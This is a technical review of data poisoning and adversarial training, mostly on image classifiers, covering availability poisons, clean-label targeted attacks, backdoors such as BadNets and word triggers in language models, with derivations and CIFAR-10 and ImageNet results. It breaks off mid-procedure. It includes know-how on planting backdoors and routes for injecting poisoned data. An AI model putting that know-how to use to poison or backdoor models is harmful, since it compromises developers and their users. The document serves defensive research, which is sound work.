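# Adversarial training against poisoned training data: what has been tested, and at what scale

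## How training data is poisoned and how adversarial training works

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It is possible because developers usually collect their data from web pages, users and public archives, in amounts too large to check by hand. Adversarial training is one of the main defences researchers have proposed. The developer changes each training example slightly, in the way that most raises the model's error, and then trains the model to give the right answer on the changed version instead of the original.

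Adversarial training can work very well on small images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The classifier got 94.62% of test images right when trained on clean data. When it was trained on six poisoned versions of the data, it got between 9.40% and 16% right in five cases and 61.35% in the sixth. Adversarial training on the poisoned data raised accuracy to between 82.84% and 86.74%.

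Few researchers have tried the defence on anything much larger. There are several possible reasons, with different implications for developers. The defence may fail on large problems or require too much computation. It may suit a kind of attack that large systems seldom face, or researchers may simply not have run the tests.

### Three kinds of poison

An availability poison, also called "unlearnable examples" or a "delusive attack", lowers accuracy on all normal inputs. One of the simplest that Tao and colleagues tested adds a faint random pattern to every training picture, with one pattern for all cats, another for all trucks, and so on. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, so the model learns the pattern and hardly anything about cats or trucks. Test pictures don't have the pattern, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 10.12%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

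A targeted poison makes the model misclassify one chosen input, which the attacker leaves unaltered. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants one particular suitcase to pass as safe and slips a few subtly changed pictures into the training set. Human checkers label these pictures correctly. The trained system then works normally, except that it classifies the attacker's suitcase as safe. In one of the paper's demonstrations, doctored pictures of Labradors made a newly trained model misclassify a picture of an otter. Poisons of this sort are called "clean-label" because each poisoned example still carries the label a human would give it.

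A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of US stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The detector they trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned images, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office had the same effect as the added square. In language models, the trigger can be a word. Early attacks used a meaningless string such as "cf", according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

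These attacks need very different amounts of poisoned data. Researchers report this amount as either a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, or a poison count, the number of poisoned examples.

Availability poisons usually work only when nearly all the training data is poisoned. In the experiments of *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), when only part of the data was poisoned, the model learned nothing from that part but still learned from the rest. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a poison that does limited damage even when mixed with clean data. A model trained only on the clean 5% of the data reached about 75% accuracy, and adding the poisoned 95% lowered that by about 9%. The most plausible availability poisoner is therefore someone who controls a whole collection, often its rightful owner. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen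 and colleagues (2025) treat the method as a way for people or companies to protect their pictures, by altering them before publication so that nobody can train a useful model on them without permission. A developer who uses adversarial training in that setting is bypassing the owner's protection.

Targeted attacks require poisoning far less of the data. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker controls under 1% of it. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their attack succeeded 80% of the time when they altered 0.05% of the images, or several hundred. An outsider could poison that many, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists the ways to do it: leaving corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, sending samples directly to a service that gathers them, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, or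 joining a system that trains on its users' own devices. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

The share of training data poisoned in a backdoor attack depends on who the attacker is. Gu and colleagues considered an outside firm that trains the model for the user, or someone who uploads a finished model for others to download. Such an attacker controls both the data and the training, and has little reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. Even so, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough in their experiments on handwritten digits. An attacker who can only contribute data has to use fewer poisoned examples, though NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more of them than relabelled ones. Unlike other poisoners, a backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into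 an input once the model is in use.

Two numbers measure what these attacks achieve. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poison produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. An availability poison succeeds by lowering clean accuracy, which a developer who keeps a trustworthy test set will notice. Targeted poisons and backdoors barely change clean accuracy, so a developer could fail to notice them. Language models have no single measure of accuracy, so Fendley and colleagues allow several measures of clean performance to be used together.

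Measuring the success rate of a targeted poison requires training many models, which may partly explain why large tests are scarce. Researchers can test one backdoored model on thousands of triggered inputs, but a model with a targeted poison yields only one success or failure, because the poison has only one target. In each experiment, Geiping and colleagues drew ten targets at random and trained eight new models for each, so each percentage in their tables is based on 80 complete training runs.

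### The poisoner's problem

Mathematically, poisoning is a problem with two levels. The poisoner chooses changes to the data, the victim trains a model on the result, and the poisoner's success depends on what the trained model then does. For a targeted poison with one target, the formula of Geiping and colleagues, in slightly simpler notation, reads:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta(\Delta)}(x^{t}),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where } \theta(\Delta) \text{ is the } \theta \text{ that minimises} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

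The right-hand side describes the victim's training. There are $N$ training examples, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\Delta_i$ is the change the poisoner makes to the image. A model with weights $\theta$ outputs $f_{\theta}(x)$ for input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that output is from a given label. The victim trains the model in the ordinary way, by finding the weights that minimize the average loss on the training set. These weights are written $\theta(\Delta)$ because they depend on the poison.

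On the left, $x^{t}$ is the target image and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker looks for changes $\Delta$ to the training images that make the trained model's loss on that label small. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the allowed changes, which alter at most $P$ images and move no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$.

This $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8, often written 8/255 because many programs rescale the values to between 0 and 1. A change of that size is hard to see. Some experiments limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel, and the two kinds of budget can't be compared directly.

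For an availability poison, the left-hand side becomes a maximum because the poisoner wants the trained model's average loss on clean data to be as high as possible. The victim's half of the problem stays the same.

The poisoner can solve this exactly for some older kinds of model. The early attacks that Goldblum and colleagues trace, on support vector machines and similar classifiers, all relied on an exact solution of the inner, right-hand problem. Neural networks have no such solution. Their training can end at many different points, and where a given run ends depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, neither of which the poisoner knows. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also explains that the poison affects the outer objective only through the trained weights. To learn how to change one pixel of one training picture, the poisoner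 would have to follow its effect through every update of the training run.

Attackers therefore approximate how poison affects training. A 2017 method simulated only several steps of training, and even this took so much memory that the poisons had to be made one at a time, for a single-layer network. MetaPoison, in 2020, was the first attack to work on full-sized networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues calculate that it takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. Their own method, gradient matching, does not simulate training. It takes one trained model and alters the poison images until the weight change they would cause points in the same direction as the weight change that would make the model misclassify the target.

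A defender preparing for the worst possible poison would face the same difficulties as the poisoner, plus another level of optimization, because the defender's training has to respond to the poisoner's choice. Standard adversarial training avoids this by solving an easier problem.

### Adversarial training, step by step

Researchers invented adversarial training against another attack altogether. In an evasion attack the model is already finished, and the attacker alters an input at test time so that the model gets it wrong. NIST credits the idea of training on such altered inputs to Goodfellow and colleagues. The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

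$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $(x, y)$ is an input with its true label, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the defence budget, the largest change the defender trains against. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change in $\mathcal{S}$ can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the model's weights, to make the average of that loss as low as possible.

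Adversarial training is also a two-level problem, but it is easier to solve than the poisoner's because the weights stay fixed while the defender searches for the worst $\delta$. The defender can work out which way to change each pixel from one gradient of the loss with respect to the input, without unrolling a training run.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step follows the rule

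$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for projection, which puts any value that has left the budget back on its edge.

Mądry and colleagues used a defence budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on CIFAR-10, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The search starts at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient there is +0.003, raising the value would raise the loss. Only the sign counts, so the value goes up by one full step, to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the next step leads to 129, which is outside the budget, and the projection puts the value back to 128. If the gradient had turned negative at 127, the value would have gone back down to 125. All 3,072 values of the picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) move at once. After seven steps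 the picture looks much the same to a person, but the model's loss on it is typically much higher. The projection must also keep every value legal, as *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) specifies, so a pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255.

Then comes the weight update. The defender keeps the altered pictures fixed, pairs them with their *true* labels, and takes one ordinary training step:

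$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. For the next batch of pictures the search begins afresh, because the weights have moved and the worst changes with them. Seven search steps for every update make the method several times as expensive as ordinary training, which matters a great deal on large datasets.

This procedure might not work, because PGD finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Searches that use gradients could still miss an isolated change that is much worse. A classical theorem says that a training step computed at the exact worst input lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions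 do not strictly hold for neural networks, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

Adversarial training gave partial protection. The CIFAR-10 model trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images that an attacker had altered with a 20-step search. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reaches 95.2% on clean images. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD learned only to give every image the same label.

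### From test inputs to training inputs

Adversarial training is a defence against altered test inputs, but it can also help against availability poisons, for a simple geometric reason. A poisoner with a budget of 8 changes each pixel value by at most 8, so the clean original is within 8 of the poisoned picture. If the defender trains the model to be right about everything within 8 of the poisoned picture, that includes the original, even though the defender has never seen it. Tao and colleagues turned this argument into a proof.

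The argument depends on the defence budget being at least as large as the attack budget, which the defender doesn't know. If the defender guesses too low, some original examples fall outside the covered region. If the defender guesses too high, the model loses accuracy to protect against changes that nobody made. Even a correct guess reduces accuracy. In the same experiments, adversarial training on entirely clean data gave 85.18% accuracy, compared with 94.62% for ordinary training, a loss of about nine percentage points with no poison to defend against.

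Another explanation is that adversarial training changes which features the model relies on. Robust and non-robust features both predict the label, but small changes to the input can reverse only the non-robust ones. The faint pattern on every cat picture is non-robust. During adversarial training, PGD can erase that pattern or replace it with the truck pattern, so the pattern no longer reliably predicts the label and the model has to rely on the cat's shape instead.

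Neither argument fully applies to the other two kinds of poison. The attacker's suitcase is not a slightly altered copy of any training picture, so a model that classifies correctly near every training picture may still misclassify the suitcase. A yellow square on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8, and the picture's label is already false. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary adversarial training gives some protection against poisoning more generally but lowers accuracy. In the paper's own method, the defender makes simulated poisons during training, instead of altered test inputs, and teaches the model to resist them.

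### What "scale" can mean

A claim that a defence has or has not worked "at scale" can refer to several things, and they do not always grow together.

| Training data | Number of examples | One example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | picture of 32 by 32 pixels | one of 10 classes |
| ImageNet | over 1 million | photograph, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels | one of 1,000 classes |
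| Web-scale image sets | hundreds of millions to billions | photograph with a caption | which caption belongs to which picture |
| Language-model pretraining | trillions of words and word pieces | stretch of text | the next word piece |

The number of training examples affects how much compute a training run needs, and it also determines how many poisoned examples a given poison rate represents. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the images, or 500. On ImageNet, a rate twenty times lower (0.05%) was enough for the attack to work, but because the dataset is much larger, that is still slightly more than 500 images. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a very low poison rate can still be a threat and that a large dataset is not necessarily safe.

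The larger the image, the more values the attacker and the defender can each adjust. An ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so a limit of 8/255 per value allows both sides a correspondingly larger total change.

The number of classes is easy to overlook because papers often name a dataset after using only part of it. Tao and colleagues, for example, ran one experiment on just two ImageNet classes, where the images are large but guessing already gives 50% accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports an availability poison that cut accuracy on all of ImageNet from 66.56% to 3.57% with a budget of only 4/255. A version that did not steer each class towards a chosen wrong one left accuracy at 45.07%, a difference the paper attributes to the large number of classes.

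Model size matters because fitting the worst-case versions of the data takes more capacity than fitting the original data, as Mądry and colleagues found with small networks. Larger models might therefore suit the defence better, if training them is affordable.

Experiments also differ in how much of the model the victim trains. Many developers download a finished network and retrain only its last layer on their own data. For ResNet-18, a common small network, and ten classes, that means training about 5,000 of some 11 million weights. Such an experiment can therefore involve a large network but very little training. When the rest of the network is frozen and public, the poisoner can predict its behaviour closely, and Geiping and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper that a simpler training procedure makes the attacker's job easier. Poisons built for last-layer retraining often fail in other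 settings. In the comparison in *Witches' Brew*, one well-known poison of this type succeeded 1.25% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, while gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time. A defence that stops poisons in last-layer retraining has therefore been tested against a well-informed attacker, but only on a small training problem. The result gives little evidence of what resources it would take to defend a full training run, or how well the defence would work there.

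Language-model pretraining data differs from the image datasets in more than size, because text is discrete. A pixel value can change slightly, from 120 to 122, but words have no equivalent small change, so neither the budget of 8/255 nor the PGD step has a direct counterpart. Defenders can instead make small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and Zhao and colleagues describe work that does this to make language models more robust. However, those changes no longer correspond to any text that a poisoner could have written. On the attack side, NIST observes that nearly all the clean-label targeted poisons it surveys have been tested only on images.

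## The first proof and tests: small changes to every training image

Tao and colleagues wanted to help a developer whose whole training set may be poisoned. Filtering is of little use here. Checking the labels reveals nothing because they are all correct, and removing every poisoned picture would leave no training data, so the developer has to learn from the poisoned pictures. Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes this possible under certain assumptions, then test it on several sets of images.

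### The theorem

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the poisoned version, in which the poisoner has moved no picture by more than $\varepsilon$. Then for any classifier $f$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}})$$

The left side, the natural risk, is the classifier's average loss on clean data. The right side, the adversarial risk, is its average loss on the poisoned data when each picture is changed within $\varepsilon$ to make the loss as high as possible. Adversarial training minimizes the adversarial risk, which lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

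The proof makes the geometric argument for the defence exact. A clean picture $x$ with label $y$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned copy $\hat{x}$, so it belongs to the region around $\hat{x}$ that the defender searches. The highest loss in a region cannot be lower than the loss at any one point in it:

$$\ell(f(x),y) \;\le\; \max_{\|x'-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)$$

Suppose the developer trains until nothing in the region has a loss above 0.1. The clean original lies somewhere in that region, so its loss is also at most 0.1. Averaging over all the pictures gives the theorem. The paper states the result for whole distributions and measures the gap between two distributions by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the furthest that any single example has to move to turn one into the other. Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so the theorem doesn't cover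 attacks that relabel examples.

The proof does not depend on how the poisoner chose the changes, so the theorem covers every poison within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. This is an advantage over a defence tuned to known attacks.

Adversarial training does depend on the label being right, because the developer trains the model to give that label throughout the region around $\hat{x}$. The region also has to contain the clean original. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for availability poisons, included a poison called One Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel of each picture by any amount. A large change puts the clean original outside a region that allows only small changes to each pixel. With this poison, adversarial training gave 14.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training gave 14.69%.

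The ceiling is also useful only if it is low, and on CIFAR-10 it is not. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on clean data and then attacked it at test time. Under the strongest combination of attacks, it classified 46.99% of the pictures correctly. If the loss counts mistakes, the theorem can guarantee this model at most 46.99% accuracy on unaltered pictures, but its actual accuracy was 82.17%. The theorem therefore explains why adversarial training should help, but not why it helps as much as it does.

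The theorem requires the worst-case loss to be low on the distribution from which the training images came, but the developer lowers it on a finite training set. Adversarially trained networks often do well on their training images and much worse on new ones, a problem known as robust overfitting. Tao and colleagues acknowledged that their defence relies on generalization and left the analysis for later. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, have since derived upper limits on the gap between the two losses. For convex losses, one term in their limit grows in proportion to the defence budget and, for a given number of training steps, does not depend on the number of training examples. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the paper derives a separate limit that also grows with the budget.

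Finally, the theorem concerns accuracy on unaltered test pictures only and gives no assurance about altered ones, a gap that later poisons exploit.

### An example small enough to calculate

Tao and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects a classifier in an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and $d$ weak features, which average only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The strong feature represents something like the shape of a cat, and the weak ones represent faint regularities in the pixels.

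With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 10{,}000$, guessing from a single weak feature would be right only 50.4% of the time. All 10,000 weak features together are exactly as informative as the strong feature.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|w\|}\right), \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$$

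where $w$ is the list of weights, $\|w\|$ is its Euclidean length and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights for clean data are the class averages themselves, 1 for the strong feature and 0.01 for each weak one. The numerator is then $1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 2$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1.41)$, or about 92%.

Suppose the poisoner can move each weak feature by up to $2\eta = 0.02$. One option is to reverse the weak features, so that their average in the +1 class falls from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier trained on this data gives them a weight of −0.01. On clean data their contribution exactly cancels that of the strong feature, so the numerator is $1 - 1 = 0$ and accuracy falls to 50%. The other option is to exaggerate the weak features, raising their average from 0.01 to 0.03. The classifier then gives them too much weight, but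 the weight still has the correct sign, and accuracy only falls to $\Phi(4/\sqrt{10})$, about 90%.

In adversarial training with the same budget of 0.02, the worst-case search can move a weak feature in the reversed data from −0.01 back to +0.01, so a negative weight does more harm than good. A positive weight is worse, because the search can move the feature to −0.03. The classifier therefore does best to ignore the weak features. On the exaggerated data, the search can only lower a weak feature from 0.03 to 0.01, its clean value, so the classifier keeps the weak features and gives them nearly the right weight.

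| Training | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 1 | 0.01 | 92.1% |
| Ordinary, weak features reversed | 1 | −0.01 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, weak features exaggerated | 1 | 0.03 | 89.7% |
| Adversarial, weak features reversed | 1 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, weak features exaggerated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 92.1% |

Adversarial training on *clean* data with this budget would also discard the weak features, since the search can move them from 0.01 to −0.01, and would end at the same 84.1%. So the defence accounts for all eight points still missing after training on the reversed data.

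With 100,000 weak features, the same formulas give 99.95% accuracy for the clean classifier and 0.3% for the one trained on reversed data, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 84.1%. So in this model, adding weak features makes the poison more harmful and increases the accuracy lost by using the defence. It is unclear how far this carries over to large photographs, where extra pixels also add strong features. The paper analyses adversarial training here only for linear classifiers.

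### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues took one of the poisons for their experiments from *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019), which trained a second network to generate harmful noise by repeatedly simulating the training of a victim. This method tries to solve the poisoner's two-level problem directly, but it is slow. Making the poison for CIFAR-10 took 7,412 minutes, or about five days.

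The other five are shortcuts. Four of them use a normally trained classifier to alter the pictures. One method pushes each picture towards a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule. If the rule sends cats to "truck", every cat picture gains faint truck-like features but keeps the label "cat", and the new model learns that those features indicate a cat. This corresponds to reversing the weak features in the Gaussian example. The other method pushes each picture further towards its own class, which corresponds to exaggerating the weak features. Each method also has a version that adds one shared pattern to all pictures of a class. These four poisons took 30 to 39 minutes each to make. The fifth adds a random pattern for each class and took about six seconds.

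The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures for a ResNet-18 with attack and defence budgets of 8/255. "Random noise" means training on pictures with random changes within the budget instead of worst-case changes.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a trained generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
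| Each picture pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each picture pushed towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Random noise hardly helps, except a little against the random patterns, so the benefit must come from the search for the worst change. An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that ordinary training fails so badly because the networks largely learn to recognize the poisoning noise. When given that noise without the pictures, their poisoned networks still produced the right label between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset.

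Adversarially trained models average 84.65% accuracy over the six poisons. That is about ten points below ordinary training on clean data, but adversarial training loses more than nine of those points even when the data is clean. The most damaging of the six poisons lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy by 2.34 points. Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

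A developer with a trustworthy test set can train in the ordinary way first and use adversarial training only if accuracy collapses. The nine-point loss is then acceptable, because the choice is between 85% accuracy and about 10%. A developer without such a test set would have to accept the loss as a precaution.

The results also agree with the Gaussian example in some detail. Pushing pictures towards a wrong class did far more harm than pushing them towards their own. Adversarial training on pictures pushed towards their own class gave slightly higher accuracy than adversarial training on clean data. Tao and colleagues found a larger difference in 2022 with a stronger version of this poison: 88.07% against 82.17% on CIFAR-10, and 62.22% against 56.15% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

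With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the defence reduced accuracy less. A ResNet-18 reached 94.8% with ordinary training on clean data and between 89.0% and 91.1% with adversarial training on the five shortcut poisons. The poisoner had made four of these poisons with a different network, VGG-16, so they did not depend on knowing the victim's design. For a DenseNet-121 trained on the random patterns, the defence did more damage than the poison. Ordinary training reached 93.5% on clean data and 93.4% on the poisoned data, but adversarial training on the poisoned data reached only 88.3%.

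Other researchers have confirmed the main finding, though not always the numbers. Qin and colleagues obtained between 69.70% and 82.51% accuracy with adversarial training on eight CIFAR-10 poisons, leaving out the one-pixel poison. Their lowest figure was for NTGA. On the same poison, Tao and colleagues (2022) obtained 82.99%, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.22%. All three groups used a ResNet-18. The spread of more than 14 points on NTGA suggests that training details matter much more than which of these older poisons the developer faces.

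More seriously, the tests show only that the defence works against poisoners who expect ordinary training, because none of the six poisons was designed with adversarial training in mind. For poisoners who expect the defence, the 2021 paper offers only the theorem, whose guarantee is very loose.

### Guessing the budget

The theorem requires a defence budget at least as large as the attack budget, which the developer seldom knows. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by holding the attack budget at a Euclidean length of 0.5 and varying the defence budget. A defence budget of about 0.4 worked best against the non-random poisons with one pattern per class, and about 0.25 worked best against the poisons with a separate change to each picture. For the random patterns, about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the effect. Larger budgets reduced accuracy slightly, and budgets that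 were too small left much of the poison's effect in place.

So the best budget was always smaller than the theorem requires. This is consistent with the theorem, because a budget as large as the attacker's is enough for the guarantee but may not be necessary for good accuracy. Presumably the search only has to disturb the false pattern enough that the network stops relying on it, even if it never reaches the clean picture. Each further increase in the budget lowers accuracy.

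Zhu and colleagues give a more recent and detailed comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four defence budgets, on clean data and ten poisons. The table shows the clean results and four of the poisons, all with an attack budget of 8/255. It leaves out the poisons built to withstand adversarial training.

| Training data | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
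| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise (from *Unlearnable Examples*) | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial poison (from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*) | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11.25% | 91.70% | 89.29% | 86.07% | 84.10% |
| Game-theoretic unlearnable examples | 12.04% | 17.66% | 71.21% | 86.54% | 84.37% |

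In the clean row, each additional 2/255 of defence budget lowers accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points, and the loss at 8/255 is almost the same as Tao and colleagues found five years earlier. The other rows show why it is hard to get by with a smaller budget. A budget of 2/255 almost completely counters one poison and barely affects another, and the developer couldn't tell from the pictures which of the two is present. The safest choice in this table is 6/255, which keeps accuracy on every poison within about two points of the clean result. Raising the budget to 8/255 lowers accuracy in every row.

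A developer could try several budgets and keep the best, but this requires a clean test set and a full adversarial training run for each budget. Tao and colleagues list the time this takes among the method's drawbacks. The repeated runs are a nuisance on CIFAR-10 and may be impractical on a dataset where one run already takes a lot of compute.

The defender also has to guess the *shape* of the region correctly, as an experiment in the 2021 paper shows. An earlier group had built pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so networks learned to read the digit and ignore the photograph. The digit acts as a very large poison. The earlier group had tried adversarial training that could change any pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it did not help. Tao and colleagues let the search alter the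 digit completely but kept the photograph fixed. They then tested a VGG-16 on pictures with randomly chosen digits, where only the photograph indicates the class. Its accuracy was 49.1% after ordinary training, 51.6% with the earlier group's region and 91.2% with the new one. The defence worked because the researchers knew where the false signal was, which a developer facing an unknown poison would not know.

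### Adding clean data

A simpler remedy is to add clean data. Tao and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of 73,257 training pictures of house numbers with 531,131 extra ones. As they added clean pictures to the poisoned set, accuracy rose with both ordinary and adversarial training. They recommend combining adversarial training with clean data.

Later figures for CIFAR-10 suggest that having some clean data is often enough without adversarial training. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports results for ordinary training on three poisons when part of the training set is clean. With 5% clean data, accuracy was between 75.6% and 84.2%. With 20%, it was between 87.6% and 91.2%, which is higher than adversarial training achieved on any of the six fully poisoned datasets in the 2021 paper's test at 8/255. Adversarial training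 is therefore the best answer to an availability poison only when the developer has almost no clean pictures or no means of getting any.

Including some clean data is not certain to defeat an availability poison. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents a poison designed to work even when 20% of the training data is clean, a share that the paper says is believed to be enough to defeat such poisons.

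When clean data is scarce, adversarial training can extract useful information from poisoned pictures, which typically contribute nothing under ordinary training. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues trained adversarially on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 and got 63.90% accuracy. When they added the other nine tenths in poisoned form, accuracy rose to 77.71% with pictures pushed towards a wrong class and to 87.49% with pictures pushed towards their own.

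### Beyond CIFAR-10 labels

The same defence also works in self-supervised learning, where a network first learns from a task that needs no human labels and the developer then reuses what it has learned. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures to predict whether each had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then used clean data to train a simple classifier on the network's internal features. With ordinary training on poisoned pictures, the final classifier's accuracy was between 14.0% and 49.8%, compared with 64.5% when the pictures were clean. With adversarial training on poisoned pictures, it was between 66.0% and 67.4%. The defence did not reduce accuracy in this test, possibly because robust features transfer better to new tasks, as Tao and colleagues suggest.

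The paper's largest pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels, come from what it calls a subset of ImageNet, taken from Feng and colleagues. The subset has 2,600 training pictures and 100 test pictures in two classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish. Its training set is about 0.2% the size of ImageNet's and about a twentieth the size of CIFAR-10's. The attack budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255), more than three times the usual budget.

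Ordinary training of a ResNet-18 gave 96% accuracy when the training pictures were clean and between 48% and 84% with the six poisons. Guessing gives 50%. Tao and colleagues report that adversarial training raised accuracy with the poisons to between 84% and 93%. Every poison became less harmful, which is encouraging because both the pictures and the budget were large.

But these numbers are much less precise than those for CIFAR-10. With 100 test pictures, one percentage point is one picture, and chance could easily move a score of 89% by several points. The outcome also varies between training runs. When Feng and colleagues repeated their own poisoning experiment on these two classes ten times, with a smaller network, accuracy averaged 54.2% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Tao and colleagues ran each test once, and they plot no result for adversarial training on clean bulbuls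 and jellyfish, so we can't separate the accuracy lost to the defence itself from any damage the poison still does. The experiment shows that adversarial training can work on large pictures, but it provides almost no evidence about training on many pictures or many classes, which are what make ImageNet hard.

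## Training against simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues train models on simulated poisons to protect them against targeted poisons and backdoors. Throughout training, the defender creates small poisons aimed at pictures whose true labels are known, then trains the model to classify both the poisons and their targets correctly. The group first presented the method at a 2021 workshop and revised the paper in 2022.

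### One training step

A network learns from small batches of examples and updates its weights after each batch. The main experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 128 pictures in a batch. The defender does the following with each batch:

1. Split it at random. Each picture has a 75% chance of joining the group to be poisoned, so that group has 96 pictures on average. The other 32 become surrogate targets, which stand in for the unknown picture that a real attacker might have chosen.
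2. Give the surrogate targets a false label, namely the label that occurs most often among the 96.
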